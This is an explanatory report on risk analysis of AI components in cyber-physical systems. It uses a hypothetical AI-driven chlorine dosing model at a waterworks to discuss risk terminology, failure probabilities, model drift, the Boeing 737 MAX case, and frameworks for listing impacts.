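# Risk Analysis of AI Components in Cyber-Physical Systems

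## Cyber-physical systems, AI components and the terms of risk analysis

A cyber-physical system uses computers to sense and control physical equipment. Examples include cars with automated driving functions, aircraft, water plants and power grids. Many such systems now contain an AI component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules, together with the surrounding processing that the rest of the system relies on. Risk analysis of AI components means establishing what harm they can cause, how and how often, and deciding whether that risk is acceptable. Most of its vocabulary comes from safety engineering, where the same word often has different meanings in different standards.

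The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines cyber-physical systems broadly. A system qualifies if it contains a flow of decisions together with a flow of information from the physical world, a flow of action on that world, or both. This includes systems that only measure and advise. The framework also includes people, as controllers, users, or the objects that the system measures and acts on.

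### The control loop

The basic unit of a cyber-physical system is the control loop, which NIST describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Operational technology is the industrial name for programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. In a control loop, a sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares this value with a target, the set point, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command and changes the physical process, which the sensor then measures again. Loops can be nested, with one loop producing the set point for another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

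In a hypothetical example, a waterworks treats 1,000 cubic metres of river water an hour and adds chlorine to kill pathogens. Some of the chlorine, called the chlorine demand, is used up reacting with dirt in the water, and the works aims to have 0.5 milligrams per litre left when the water enters the mains. An inner loop holds the dose at its set point. A flow meter measures the chlorine feed, and a programmable controller compares the reading with the set point and adjusts the speed of the dosing pump. An outer loop supplies the set point using the AI component, a small model trained on five years of plant records. The model estimates the chlorine demand from the river's turbidity (cloudiness), temperature and acidity, and the set point is that estimate plus 0.5 milligrams per litre. An analyser near the end of the contact tank, 40 minutes downstream of the pump, measures the remaining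 chlorine.

On an ordinary day the chlorine demand is 1.2 milligrams per litre, the model estimates it correctly, and the pump delivers 1.7. After a storm the demand rises to 2.4, but the model estimates only 1.4. The inner loop then delivers 1.9 as commanded, with every meter and pump working, and the dirt uses up all of it. By the time the analyser registers a low reading, the tank holds about 670 cubic metres of water with no chlorine left.

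### Where AI components sit

Engineers commonly describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the equipment at level 0 to the business networks at levels 4 and 5. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that places AI applications within this hierarchy.

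| Purdue level | Typical equipment | AI uses among the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of training data, mainly for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems, operators' screens | Predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
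| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, archives of past readings | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for workflow, analysis of combined plant and business data |

Predictive models are thus typical of levels 0 to 3, close to the equipment, while large language models mostly work in business systems, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. The chlorine model belongs at level 1 or 2, depending on which computer runs it. The US National Security Agency, whose 2026 guidance is covered in ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, says such installations are becoming more common.

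How much harm a component can do depends less on its Purdue level than on whether its output changes the process directly or passes through a person first. CISA and its partners urge particular caution with AI that acts on control directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Advice can also do damage, but more slowly. The same guidance includes a fictional assessment of a level 3 application, a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk listed is that the owner might replace equipment too early. A missed warning followed by a breakdown is more likely to injure somebody. The Purdue model also fits plants better than vehicles. In a car, a vision model may trigger the brakes within a fraction of a second, with no hierarchy of site networks in between.

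### From error to risk

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes that standards disagree on the terms for what goes wrong in a system, and adopts the definitions in the software vocabulary ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765. An error is a human action, or a state of the system, that produces an incorrect result. At the waterworks, the error was an engineer's decision to delete storm days from the training records as outliers. A fault is the form the error takes in the software, in this case a model that underestimates the demand of muddy water. This fault can go unnoticed through a dry summer. A failure is the inability to perform a required function within specified limits. If the specification allows the estimate to be off by 0.3 milligrams per litre, the storm-day estimate, which is off by 1.0, is a failure. This failure is systematic because it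 comes from the design and recurs under the same conditions, whereas a random failure comes from wear or chance.

The storm-day estimate is also an erroneous decision, meaning an output that is wrong for the situation although the hardware and code run as built. If the specification is loose, an erroneous decision may not count as a failure. For example, if the specification had tolerated an error of 1.0, the component would not have failed, but the water would have been just as unsafe. Khlaaf argues more generally that safety work has to cover the harm a system can do while meeting its specification.

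A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. In the example, it is the state in which unchlorinated water flows from the tank into the mains. This definition follows System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for causes of accidents in how a system controls its processes. The glossary of *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that can lead to a loss when combined with particular environmental conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, gives the broader safety-engineering definition "potential source of harm", which would also cover the model and the chlorine store. The narrower definition is more useful for measurement because an instrument can detect a state and an analyst can count the hours the plant spends in it.

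Harm is the injury, damage or loss, in this case illness among people who drank the water. It need not fall on individuals. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, includes damage to organisations, society and the environment, and counts those whom an incident affects indirectly. The meaning of "impact" varies more. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) separates the direct consequence of an event from its impact, which is the effect on people, society and the environment. For the working analyst, an impact is a harm sorted into a category with its own unit. The waterworks would need at least three categories, measured in cases of illness, hours without supply and the cost of flushing the mains.

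Risk, finally, is the severity of possible harm taken together with its probability. The EU AI Act defines it in nearly those words.

### The chain from wrong output to downstream harm

These terms form a chain from a wrong output to a hazardous state, then direct harm, then downstream harm. Downstream harm reaches people or systems through others affected first, often after the original error has ended. For example, if a bottling plant in the town drew water on the storm day, it might have to recall its product a week later, long after the chlorine had returned to normal.

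The chain can stop at any link, which makes it useful for estimation. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chlorine model underestimates demand by more than 0.5 milligrams per litre 12 times a year. An operator sees the analyser's reading and shuts the outlet valve in time in five of every six cases, which leaves two hazardous states a year. One hazardous state in 20 coincides with enough pathogens in the river to make people ill. The expected number of outbreaks is then 12 × 1/6 × 1/20, or 0.1 a year. An accuracy score for the model is relevant only to the first number. The other two depend on the operator and the river, so a change of staffing could double the risk without any change to the model.

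NIST illustrates the last link with an example that involves no AI. A fault in the microwave network of a power grid's control system leaves the operators without monitoring and control. A large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance causes spreading blackouts that can stop refineries, pipelines and water treatment. AI components add more routes for failures to spread. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and security in critical infrastructure, lists shared models, data flows and automated decision processes among the ways failures pass from one system to another. If the neighbouring waterworks bought the same chlorine model, the same storm may also disable the water supply that the town would have used as a backup.

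### Severity, probability and exposure

The frequency of outbreaks does not measure their severity. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) adopt an approach from the study of natural disasters, in which risk depends on the hazard, on exposure (who or what the hazard could reach) and on vulnerability (how easily it would harm them). If any of the three is absent, there is no risk. Suppose 20,000 people drink the unchlorinated water and one in 1,000 of them falls ill. Each outbreak then causes 20 cases, and the expected harm is 0.1 × 20, or two cases a year. If the works divided its mains so that each tank served only 5,000 people, the expected harm would fall to half a case a year, even if the AI component made the same mistakes. Zanotti and colleagues value this approach because it helps identify remedies outside the AI system, though they caution that there is no single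 notion of risk.

Analysts mainly express the result as an expected value or as an index. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on continual AI risk estimation, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated time horizon, so each outcome counts in proportion to its probability and its harm. The two cases a year are an expected value. Khlaaf instead uses an index, adapted from the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, which places each hazard in one of 20 cells according to four grades of severity and five of frequency, from "frequent" to "improbable". An index requires less data but is coarse, and the severity grades in Khlaaf's version, written for general-purpose models, include incitement and radicalisation, which are not relevant to a waterworks. An expected value does not distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones. One event in 1,000 years that made 2,000 people ill would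 also average two cases a year, but few town councils would regard the two situations as equal.

### The operational design domain

These probabilities depend on the conditions in which the system runs. A system's operational design domain is the written statement of the conditions in which its designers intend it to work. The idea comes from automated driving, where a vehicle that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. Khlaaf argues that without such a statement a risk assessment has no boundary, because the system's possible uses, and therefore its possible harms, are unlimited.

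For a system with an AI component, two domains need to be written down. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the design domain of its machine-learning part. It proposes a tabular language for both because developers had no further guidance on how to define them. At the waterworks, the plant has to run in all river conditions, and turbidity can reach 200 units. Suppose the model's developers had declared a limit of 40. Plant records show that the river exceeds 40 for about 60 hours a year, so the analyst has to find out what sets the dose during those hours. If nothing takes over from the model, the storm-day estimate leaves the town with unsafe water without violating any specification.

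Declared ranges alone can mislead because they don't show how well the training data covers combinations of conditions. For example, cold water and muddy water may each fall within the declared limits, while the training records contain barely an hour of both together.

### The analyst's tasks

The work runs in a fixed order, and each task has a product that the next one needs.

1. Describe the system: a diagram of the control loops and a statement of the operational design domain.
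2. List the impacts: a register of impact categories, each with a unit.
3. Trace the impacts to causes: a set of scenarios, each leading from a wrong output to a harm.
4. Estimate erroneous decisions: a rate per hour or per use, with its uncertainty.
5. Estimate loss of control: the probability that neither the automation nor the people responsible can keep the system in a safe state, or return it to one, in time.
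6. Estimate downstream harm: who else suffers, how much and for how long.
7. Combine the estimates: a loss curve, which is the probability distribution of total loss over a stated period.
8. Judge the result: a comparison with operating data and with the acceptance criteria, followed by a decision to accept the risk, restrict the use or change the design.

When the design changes, the analyst returns to the earlier tasks, and Khlaaf has assessors recalculate each hazard's index after every set of mitigations. Khlaaf leaves the estimation of likelihood out of scope and calls it an open problem, since the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Industrial practice has not solved this problem either. In *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, Morozov, Fabarisov, Vock and several co-authors (2026) reviewed 95 papers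 and concluded that current industrial methods lag behind the systems they have to assess.

No one profession can carry out all eight tasks. Safety engineers usually trace the hazards and write the safety requirements. Operators know how the plant behaves in a storm and how long a person takes to reach the valve. For security, NIST recommends a team with at least an IT specialist, a control engineer, a control system operator, a network security expert, a manager and someone from physical security, with advice from the vendor. That list includes no one who understands the trained model, but the 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners adds AI experts. Regulators decide what evidence is enough. For example, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects evidence that an AI-based system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain (*EASA Approach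 to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, 2026).

Safety concerns what a system does to its surroundings, while security concerns what an adversary does to the system. Both can involve the same hazardous state. An intruder who falsifies the turbidity readings can make the chlorine model underestimate demand, just as the storm did. For this reason, Khlaaf treats a threat as one type of hazard and places the security analysis inside the safety analysis. The probabilities still need separate treatment, because weather records give the frequency of storms but not of attacks, and an intruder who knows the plant can wait until the analyser is away for repair. NIST acknowledges that protective measures can also conflict. For example, a login screen on the operator's console keeps strangers out but also delays the operator who has to shut the valve.

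## How failures of AI components differ from failures of conventional software

Safety engineers assess hardware and software differently because they fail for different reasons. A pump wears out at a rate that tests can measure, while a program fails because of mistakes in its design. An AI component is software, so its failures also come from its design. However, the usual ways of preventing such failures depend on written requirements and readable code, and a trained model has little of either. Specialists disagree about whether analysts can instead assign the component a failure probability, as they do for a pump.

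### Safety targets and assurance levels

Civil aviation separates the two methods clearly. Engineers list the failure conditions of a planned system, such as the loss of a warning, and grade each by the worst effect it could credibly have. This grade determines both a safety target and a development assurance level (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). The safety target limits the average probability of the failure condition, and the development assurance level prescribes how rigorously the developers must work. Both become stricter as severity rises. A minor condition, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, may occur once in 1,000 flight hours. For flight control, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous operation.

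Engineers divide the safety target among the hardware parts and confirm that the parts together meet it. Software developers work to an assurance level instead of a share of the target. The levels run from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could be catastrophic. Higher levels require more testing, requirements tracing and independent review. EASA describes this as translating an objective such as "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process when the concern is development errors.

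DO-178C, the guideline for airborne software, warns that an assurance level does not imply a failure rate. The mailing-list post *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* quotes an explanation from the previous edition, whose drafters had wanted numerical requirements. They examined methods for estimating the probability of errors remaining after verification and concluded that none gave results trustworthy enough for the purpose. They therefore objected to the available measurements, not to the idea that software has a failure probability.

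The aviation limit applies to the flight-control function as a whole, and developers do not measure the software against it. It is therefore a weaker precedent than it appears in *Bounding the Black Box*, which presents it as proof that AI regulation could also use measurable thresholds. Railway functions similarly have safety integrity levels, each with a tolerable rate of hazards, which *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists as below 10⁻⁶ per hour at level 2 and below 10⁻⁸ at level 4. Khlaaf notes that software developers meet such levels by using increasingly rigorous techniques, not by counting failures.

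### Random and systematic failures

The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) takes the distinction between random hardware errors and systematic errors from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Random hardware errors "can occur unpredictably during the lifetime of a hardware element" and follow a probability distribution, as when a particle of radiation flips a bit in a memory chip. Systematic errors follow deterministically from a cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove them. The standard covers both kinds for hardware but only systematic errors for software.

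In a hypothetical example, a water company runs 100 identical dosing pumps for 10,000 hours each, and 20 of them fail. The failure rate is one per 50,000 hours, which helps to predict next year's failures even if nobody knows why any particular pump broke. All 100 pumps also run the same faulty control program, which divides by the flow reading and stops if the reading is zero. Each copy may run for years without trouble, but it will stop when its flow reading reaches zero. Running more copies under the same conditions gives the analyst no new information, and replacing a failed copy does not help because the new one has the same fault.

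Some systematic failures look random. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, in which two parts of a program access the same variable at the wrong moment. That timing may seldom recur, so the program seems to fail by chance, even though the cause is in the design.

### A conventional case: the Boeing 737 MAX

Software without machine learning can also make harmful decisions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the flight-control software of the 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). When a sensor reported a high angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to bring the nose down.

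MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the crew kept raising it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died. In both crashes, the code ran without malfunction, and the error was in MCAS's decision to push the nose down.

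The accidents resulted from mistaken assumptions behind the requirements, so more careful programming would not have prevented them. In its safety assessment, Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. That rating allowed the design to depend on a single sensor. Because severity determines both the safety target and the assurance level, one wrong assumption about pilots can weaken both.

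Once engineers knew the cause, they could describe the fault in a sentence and correct it. The revised software compares the two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can counter with the control column. A trained model rarely contains a rule that engineers can rewrite in this way.

### What learning from data changes

AI components differ from conventional software mainly in how they are specified. Steimers and Schneider (2022), in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, point out that developers of conventional software turn a written specification into code, whereas in machine learning the training data has to convey the specification implicitly. Engineers tend to choose machine learning for tasks they can't fully describe in rules, such as recognising a person in an image, so a complete specification was never available.

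This weakens testing. If a tank alarm should sound at 80% full, a tester can try 79, 80 and 81 and learn most of what they need to know. Steimers and Schneider note that this kind of boundary test is difficult for AI because the range of possible situations is so large and complex. Khlaaf adds that static analysis and formal verification, which inspect or prove properties of ordinary code, have no equally developed counterparts for trained models. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that machine learning developers repeatedly adjust data and models, whereas aviation standards require documented phases in a fixed order. It also cites a review that found no single certification method sufficient at every level of criticality.

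Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. Steimers and Schneider consider a robot arm that must not reach for a human. It is hard to specify how to recognise people in every posture and kind of clothing. If the arm may instead grip only certain workpieces, the designers can describe those completely, and people nearby are still safe from its grip.

Wrong outputs are also hard to notice. A conventional program often fails visibly, by crashing or reporting an error, though it can also issue a plausible but wrong command, as MCAS did. A trained model usually fails by producing a plausible but wrong output. In the waterworks example, the chlorine model estimated a demand of 1.4 milligrams per litre on the storm day, which would have been normal on another day. A model's own measure of confidence may not reveal the error. When a model sorts inputs into classes, its decision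 looks safe if the input is far from the boundary between two classes. Steimers and Schneider warn that this distance means little where training data is sparse, because the data did not determine the boundary's position there. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) therefore proposes a separate monitor that detects failures of the AI component and moves the system to a safe state.

A model's accuracy also depends on the situation. It can be nearly perfect in the situations that dominate its training data and consistently wrong in a rare one, and an average score hides the difference. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO 26262 was not designed to address such performance limits. The paper raises particular concern about driver-assistance components that safety engineers have rated "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management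 is enough. Developers often leave these components out of rigorous safety evaluation, even though slightly inaccurate perception can create a hazard.

### Model drift

A model's accuracy can decline after installation even if nobody changes the model, usually because the plant or its surroundings change. Engineers call this model drift. Steimers and Schneider distinguish data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the correct output.

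Changing seasons, different lighting or a replacement sensor with a different electrical bias can cause data drift. Suppose the waterworks installs a new turbidity meter that reads 20% lower than the old one. The river is the same, but the model now receives readings typical of clearer water, so it underestimates the chlorine demand.

Steimers and Schneider illustrate concept drift with a model that uses distance measurements to judge how close an operator may safely stand to a machine. If the factory later runs the machine faster, the safe distance grows, so the model's old answer is wrong even though the sensor readings look the same. Concept drift could also occur at the waterworks if a factory upstream started to discharge a colourless chemical that uses up chlorine. Chlorine demand would rise from 1.2 to 1.6 milligrams per litre, while turbidity, temperature and acidity would stay at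 their usual values.

The two kinds of drift require different checks. Comparing current readings with the training data can reveal the new meter, but not the chemical. To detect the chemical, the operators have to compare the model's estimates with the chlorine that the analyser measures downstream. CISA and its partners warn that changes to a production process can affect a model's performance, so an engineer who replaces a meter or speeds up a machine may change the AI component's risk without modifying the component. A fixed dosing formula would have the same weakness, but its variables are written down, so an engineer can see what it leaves out. Models that continue learning in operation can also move away from their original specification.

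### Finding and repairing faults

When a conventional program fails, a programmer can usually trace the output back to particular lines of code. In a complex model, thousands or millions of numbers contribute to each output, and no single number is responsible for a fault. CISA and its partners warn that this makes errors difficult to diagnose and correct and can lengthen recovery. Steimers and Schneider recommend simple models that people can interpret and check, but acknowledge that these are often less accurate.

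Engineers usually repair a model by adding data and training it again. Retraining can change every output, including those that were correct. If the waterworks restored the storm days to the training records, the new model might handle muddy water well but give slightly worse estimates for cold, clear water. The engineers would therefore have to repeat the tests for all conditions, not only for storms.

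Some faults in an AI component are ordinary programming errors. Khlaaf cites a case in which a calculation in an autonomous vehicle's software produced "not a number", the computer's code for an undefined result, and caused uncontrolled acceleration. Engineers can find and correct such a fault with conventional methods, so the analyst should separate it from errors the model has learned.

| | Hardware part | Conventional software | AI component |
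|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cause of failure | Wear or chance | Mistake in requirements or code | Gap in training data or limit of the model; also ordinary code faults |
| Specification | Physical ratings | Written requirements | Partly implicit in the data |
| Typical sign of failure | Part stops or degrades | Crash, error message or wrong output | Plausible wrong output |
| Effect of time | Part wears out | Code stays the same, but its assumptions may become outdated | Accuracy drifts as inputs or the plant change |
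| Repair | Replace the part | Correct the code and retest | Retrain and retest broadly |
| Identical copies | Mostly fail at different times | Share every fault | Share every fault |
| Accepted safety evidence | Measured failure rate | Rigour of development | In dispute |

Shared faults are thus not peculiar to AI, although they matter greatly when many vehicles or plants use the same model.

### Can an AI component have a failure probability?

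Khlaaf (2023) argues that methods developed for random hardware failures do not suit AI. These methods, including failure mode and effects analysis, assume parts with known functions and measured failure rates. Software failures come from design mistakes, which a failure rate does not help engineers find. Analysing one part at a time also misses failures caused by interactions between parts. In Khlaaf's view, machine learning makes these problems worse because the models are large, complex and nondeterministic.

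Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, reaches a different conclusion. The 2025 paper does not cite Khlaaf, but it contains what amounts to a reply. A trained model that has stopped learning is deterministic: the same input always gives the same output, whether right or wrong. The inputs, however, vary with the world around the system. If each input has some probability of occurring, there is also a probability that the model will receive one that it gets wrong. Pai defines the failure probability as

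P(failure) = Σ p(x) · e(x)

where the sum covers all possible inputs x, p(x) is the probability of input x, and e(x) is 1 if the model's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The result is the share of wrong outputs over a very long run.

Suppose the river at the waterworks has only three conditions, and each gives the model one fixed set of readings. The model makes one estimate an hour.

| River | Share of hours, p(x) | Wrong output? e(x) | p(x) · e(x) |
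|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloudy | 0.093 | 0 | 0 |
| Muddy | 0.007 | 1 | 0.007 |

The failure probability is 0.007 per estimate, or about 60 hours of wrong estimates a year. In a wetter year, with muddy water 2% of the time, the same model's failure probability would rise to 0.02, or about 175 hours. The figure therefore depends on both the model and the river, so a plant on another river cannot simply adopt it.

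Pai is right that a systematic failure can have a probability. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) similarly argues that systematic faults contribute to a system's actual failure rate, even though standards set numerical targets only for random ones. The paper suggests forecasting how often a remaining fault will become active, particularly for AI components, which are likely to retain such faults. Without a forecast, the calculation omits the component, which has the same effect as assuming that it never fails. This may be tolerable for rigorously developed conventional software, but not for a model that is known to be wrong 60 hours a year.

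Khlaaf is right that the 0.007 failure rate does not explain the failures, which occur because an engineer deleted the storm days. The failures are also not independent. Suppose the 60 muddy hours come in 12 storms of five hours each. Four out of five wrong hours are then followed by another, so the chance that any two consecutive hours are both wrong is 0.007 × 0.8, or about one in 180. If wrong estimates were independent, the chance would be 0.007 × 0.007, or about one in 20,000. An analyst who assumed independence would therefore greatly underestimate the risk of a long period of unsafe water. Running a second copy of the model as a check would not help, because it would make the same mistake.

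Pai recognises part of this problem. The paper's example is a camera system that warns pilots of no-entry signs, in which successive images resemble each other and so are not independent. Pai treats the failures as random only to set requirements, and says that engineers must use realistic, dependent data to verify that the system meets them. Pai also cautions that the failure probability stays constant only while the input distribution is stable. If the distribution drifts, the analyst needs a new estimate.

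Khlaaf and Pai disagree about determinism partly because they have different systems in mind. Khlaaf is largely concerned with general-purpose models such as GPT-3, while Pai analyses a fixed image-recognition network. CISA and its partners note that engineers usually build randomness into large language models so that the same prompt can produce different responses. The formula still works if e(x) is redefined as the probability of a wrong response, such as 0.2 for a prompt that the model gets wrong one time in five. It is harder to apply the formula to a general-purpose assistant because nobody knows the full range of prompts it will receive or has defined a correct answer to each. The waterworks, by contrast, can estimate how often the river is muddy and measure the actual chlorine demand. Pai's approach is therefore most convincing for a narrow task with good operating records.

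Measuring reliability also works better for modest safety targets. The missing warning in Pai's example is a minor failure condition, which is allowed to occur once in 1,000 flight hours. A few thousand hours of representative operation could therefore provide useful evidence. A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require billions of hours, so the old objection to measuring software reliability still applies at that level.

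A model's accuracy cannot be compared directly with a required hazard rate, because accuracy is the proportion of outputs that are correct and a hazard rate is the number of dangerous events per hour. At 99% accuracy, a detector that examines ten images a second makes 360 errors an hour, whereas a system that makes one decision a year averages about one error per million hours. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* compares the 80–99% accuracy typical of AI models with the hazard rates required on railways and concludes that the models fall short, but that comparison also requires the number of decisions per hour and the probability that a wrong decision creates a hazard.

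*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) suggests a useful compromise, treating a model somewhat like hardware whose failure rate changes with temperature. For the chlorine model, the analyst would report a failure probability of 0 in clear and cloudy water and 1 in muddy water, rather than only the average of 0.007. This still provides failure probabilities but also shows engineers where to look for the cause. The paper adds that the computer running the model can fail too, so the total should include its hardware failure rate.

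Pai expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a safety target for AI components in aircraft. Other approaches limit reliance on the model. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) uses a scheme that classifies an AI system first by its role, from making automated decisions within a safety function to having no influence on one, and then by whether existing techniques are fully, partly or not at all sufficient to develop and review the technology. The paper's design also includes a non-AI backup. At the waterworks, the backup could be a fixed rule that doses at least 3 milligrams per litre whenever turbidity exceeds 40 units. That rule would be conventional software with a written requirement, which engineers could test at 39, 40 and 41 units.

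## Listing the impacts and deciding which are new

The analyst's second task is to list the impacts. Any kind of harm left off the list will also be missing from every later estimate. Security teams' standard list of three impacts fits physical systems poorly, and several recent publications propose extra categories for AI. Most of these categories describe how AI leads to harms that already appear on older lists.

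### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Cybersecurity traditionally describes impacts through three properties of information. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered it, and availability means that users can get it when they need it. CISA and its partners define security in these terms.

On the storm day at the waterworks, all three properties were intact. No outsider read the plant's data, the turbidity readings reached the model unaltered, and the model, controller and pump were all running. Yet the town received water without chlorine, and an analyst who had listed only those three properties would have recorded no impact.

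Knowing which of the three properties was violated also reveals little about how much damage will result. An intruder breaches integrity by changing a turbidity reading from 20 units to 19 or from 200 to 20, but only the second change is likely to make people ill. Malm, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments*, recommend that security specialists work with safety specialists, especially when identifying risks.

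*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) describes two ways security specialists have already extended the list. The Parkerian Hexad adds authenticity, possession or control, and utility. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) adds some secondary losses, such as damage to reputation and legal penalties. The hexad still describes only the condition of information, and the losses that FAIR adds fall mainly on the organisation, so neither extension helps much in describing an injury to a pedestrian.

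### The objectives tree

A different way to build the list is to start from what an organisation wants to protect. *Assessing and Forecasting Cybersecurity Impacts* (Couce-Vieira, Rios Insua and Kosgodagan, 2020) takes this approach and arranges the objectives in a tree with two branches. The monetary branch contains operating costs, lost income, the cost of cybersecurity, economic damage to individuals and other costs. The non-monetary branch contains fatalities, physical and mental injuries, injuries to personal rights, environmental damage and reputation.

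In a 2019 doctoral thesis, *Decision Models for Cybersecurity Risk Analysis*, Couce-Vieira explains that some objectives cannot be expressed in money and others should not be, with harm to people as the main example. Couce-Vieira also looks for ways to measure reputation, personal rights and environmental damage in units of their own. Keeping the branches separate at this stage lets analysts estimate both an injury and a broken pump before deciding how to compare them.

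The losses from the storm day are easy to place in the tree. Illness belongs under physical injuries, the cost of flushing the mains under operating costs, unpaid water bills under lost income, and the bottling plant's product recall under harm to other organisations. The model's underestimate of chlorine demand does not belong in the tree because it is the cause of these losses, not another loss.

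### Mapping trustworthy AI onto the tree

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, such as validity, safety, fairness and privacy. In *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (2024), Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues asked what an organisation stands to lose when an AI system lacks each characteristic, and looked for that loss in the tree.

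| Characteristic | Losses in the tree if the system lacks it |
|---|---|
| Validity (accuracy, reliability, robustness) | Operating costs, lost income, other costs, reputation, risk management costs |
| Safety | Fatalities, physical and mental injuries; indirectly, economic damage to people, the organisation and third parties |
| Fairness | Injuries to personal rights, personal economic damage, physical and mental injuries, reputation, compliance costs |
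| Security and resilience | Risk management costs |
| Transparency, accountability, human oversight | Reputation, compliance costs |
| Explainability and interpretability | Operating costs, lost income, other costs, reputation, risk management costs |
| Privacy | Injuries to personal rights, compliance costs |

Camacho and colleagues conclude that the tree, "with appropriate modifications", covers the new impacts in NIST's framework, the EU AI Act and a 2021 Stanford report on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. In their mapping, they make modest modifications and add no new branches. They widen the cost of cybersecurity to include the cost of managing AI risk, and they extend reputation to cover ethical failings. For discrimination, they point to a United Nations index of human rights, which the tree's designers had already used as a source of specific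 injuries to rights.

Two of the tree's three designers also worked on the mapping, so this is partly an assessment of their own work. The table links poor accuracy to financial and reputational harm but not to injury, although an inaccurate vision model in a vehicle could overlook a pedestrian and cause a death. The tree has a place for that death, but an analyst who read only the table's row on validity would miss it. Even with the complete tree available, the paper's worked example, a fleet of automated rental vehicles, lists only financial loss, equipment damage and downtime as impacts, although the paper mentions that jamming a vehicle's signals could cause accidents that hurt its users.

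### Proposals for separate AI categories

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners contains a non-exhaustive table of ten AI risks in industrial plants. These include model drift, outputs that nobody can explain, poor data quality, alarm errors, dependency on AI, difficulty connecting AI to older equipment, and added complexity. Alarm errors can stop a plant unnecessarily, and they distract operators, who may then make mistakes. Operators who depend on the AI can miss critical information when the AI misses it, and over time they may forget how to run the equipment by hand.

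The agencies list the resulting impacts in a separate column. A plant manager would have known most of them before AI, including reduced availability, safety risks, financial loss, damaged equipment and damage to reputation. However, the column is not fully consistent. For dependency on AI, it lists "dependence on technology", which restates the risk, and it lists no safety impact, although the description beside it includes operators missing safety-related information.

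Khan and Prithula present a much larger list, a taxonomy called HARM66+ with at least 66 types of harm in 11 categories. Five categories cover harm to the world around people, including the environment, infrastructure and the economy, and six cover harm to individuals, including their bodies, minds and finances. They argue that older security models suited bounded systems and miss harms that spread across society or are hard to attribute. They report that more than 1,500 recorded AI incidents fit their categories.

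To justify the 11 categories, they removed each in turn and asked whether the others could still express every morally important harm. Each removal left some harm that the remaining categories could not express. This test can show that a category is needed, but not that the categories don't overlap. For example, HARM66+ lists workforce and employment harm under economic harms and job loss under financial harms, so a courier replaced by a delivery robot would fit both. Fraud also appears in two categories.

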